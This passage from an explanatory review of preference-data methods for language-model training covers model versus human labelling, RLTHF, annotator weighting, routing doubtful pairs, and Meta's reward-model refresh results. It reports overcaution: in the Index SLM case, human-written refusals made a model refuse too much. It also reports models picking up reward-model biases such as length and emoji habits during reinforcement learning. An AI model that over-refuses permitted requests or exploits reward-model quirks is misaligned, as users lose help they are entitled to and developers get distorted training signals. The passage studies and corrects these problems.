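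Nvidia used the reward model for reinforcement learning only on prompts from the same preference data, since unfamiliar prompts could make training collapse. It also left out maths and competitive programming, where automatic checks are more reliable. In an early experiment that did not exclude maths prompts, performance on a maths competition benchmark fell by 2%. The final run raised Arena Hard scores by 18 to 20 points but lowered scores on a test of following precise instructions by 12 to 21 points, which Nvidia had to repair in a later training stage.

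Reports from 2026 show a similar division of labour, with fewer direct human choices in some steps:

- *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) trains on HelpSteer3, a set of votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site, and synthetic safety data. Its reward model writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them.
- For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia sampled several chat responses from another developer's model, GLM-5, and a reward model picked the best for SFT. Some of the earlier turns in these conversations are deliberately mediocre, and the model trains only on the last one, so it learns to recover from a poor start.
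- *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from October, describes DPO pairs with no human choice at all. The model being trained writes four responses, and an LLM judge scores them from 1 to 10. The best and worst become a pair if the best scores above 6 and leads by at least 2 points.
- *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), also from October, keeps a stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback for the larger model, but the smaller one gets only SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

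*Index SLM Technical Report* (July 2026), which describes more than 100,000 preference pairs, is the clearest example of using the two sources for different tasks. For creative writing, where many answers are acceptable, a reward model scores the model's own responses. For instructions with precise constraints, people build and label the pairs. For safety, the developers first used refusals written by people as the chosen responses. This text was very unlike the model's own, and the model began refusing too much and lost other abilities. Refusals that the model wrote itself, under a special system prompt, avoided both problems. People were therefore the better source for precise instructions but the worse source for refusals, a difference that an experiment mixing whole datasets by cost would not reveal.

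### Sending only some pairs to people

Within a single task, a developer can let a model label most pairs and send the rest to people, but it is hard to know which pairs to send.

Suppose a language model labels 10,000 pairs and gets 1,500 wrong, and the developer can afford 1,000 human labels. If annotators who are right 83% of the time (the rate estimated earlier from how often they agree) relabelled a random 1,000 pairs, they would make 170 errors where the model had made 150. If the developer could instead find 1,000 pairs of which the model had mislabelled half, the same annotators would cut the errors from 500 to 170. But such pairs are often hard for people too, and if annotators got only 65% of them right, 350 errors would remain. Routing pairs to people therefore reduces errors only where they are more accurate than the model, which is another reason to give annotators time and search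 engines.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find doubtful pairs from a reward model's scores:

1. A language model labels every pair.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels.
3. The developer sorts the pairs by how far the chosen response outscores the rejected one. A large positive gap suggests that the label fits the general pattern, and a gap near or below zero suggests a mistake.
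4. The developer flips the labels with the most negative gaps and sends the next ones up to people.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the most trustworthy model labels, and the process repeats.

On Anthropic's dialogue data and OpenAI's summary comparisons, this method matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human effort. Models trained on the resulting labels did better than models trained on the fully human-labelled data.

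The method finds labels that are inconsistent with the rest of the data, so it will miss systematic errors. If the language model always picks the longer response, the reward model learns to do the same and gives those pairs large positive gaps. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a sample of the high-gap pairs, but the sample covers less than 0.1% of the data. This check would probably expose a language model that had misunderstood the task, but not a milder bias.

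Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, add the question of whose preferences the model is getting wrong. They estimate the error in each machine label as

estimated error = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

where p is the small model's estimate of the probability that a given person prefers response 1, and q is the average estimate from three stronger models. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.4, the error is 0.49. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25, so the method favours pairs on which the models disagree over pairs on which they are all unsure. It then gives extra weight to people whose preferences the data represents poorly. With the researchers' stronger setting, an improvement counts about two and a half times as much for someone whose labels score 0.7 for accuracy as for someone at 0.9.

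With human labels on 20% of the comparisons, this recovered 75–86% of the gap between training entirely on AI labels and training entirely on true ones. However, the people in this test were written profiles with synthetic preferences. Real people might be harder to predict, especially if all the models share a misconception. Jian and colleagues tested one model that was wrongly certain a Jordanian would choose freedom over security. If all four models made that mistake, the estimated error would be close to zero, so developers wouldn't ask a Jordanian to label the comparison.

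Two other methods change who receives the doubtful items. *HyPAC* (2026) routes each one to a weak model, a strong model or a person, and sets the cut-offs so that the overall error rate very probably stays below a limit the user chooses. This guarantee depends on the human labels being correct, which is a big assumption for preferences. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends uncertain pairs to a stronger language model during reinforcement learning. This is faster than waiting for people, but the stronger model can't supply information that only people have.

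### Which checks help?

Almost every pipeline tests its reward model on held-out human labels. Meta's results with CharacterFlywheel suggest that these test labels need more care than the training labels. Meta had three annotators judge each pair in a set, then trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed and another on one randomly chosen label per pair. Both models were about 71% accurate on test pairs with unanimous labels.

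The choice of test pairs made a much bigger difference. Training raised the reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0% on unanimous pairs, but only from 59.0% to 60.2% on pairs with a single random label. A developer with only the second test might have concluded that training had hardly worked. If money for repeated votes is short, it seems best to spend it on the test set. Nie and colleagues caution that this was a test of engagement, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement in the training data as well.

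Meta also has the best evidence for refreshing the reward model. The table shows how often successive versions matched annotators' choices in four batches of comparisons from late 2024. Each version trained on all the data up to the month in its name.

| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
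| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model less than a month old was only a little better than chance on the next batch. Adding new labels restored its accuracy without reducing its accuracy on old batches. Part of the surprisingly steep drop may come from changes in the product or the annotators' questions, and pairs from the same batch may be easy to predict because they resemble each other. Even so, a developer who used September's reward model to select data in December would have relied on a very weak filter.

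Prompts also become outdated. Meta trained two copies of a model by reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and one on prompts from conversations with older versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on newer prompts scored 10.6% higher on depth and 1.6% higher on breadth.

To catch unwanted habits, Meta counts features such as length, emojis and stock phrases in both the responses it selects and those it rejects. Meta can see from these counts that a habit is spreading, but not always why. When emojis became too common, Meta suspected the reward model and removed all emojis from the text before scoring it. The average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The model was copying emojis from earlier turns of the conversations in its prompts, so Meta had to clean those turns as well.
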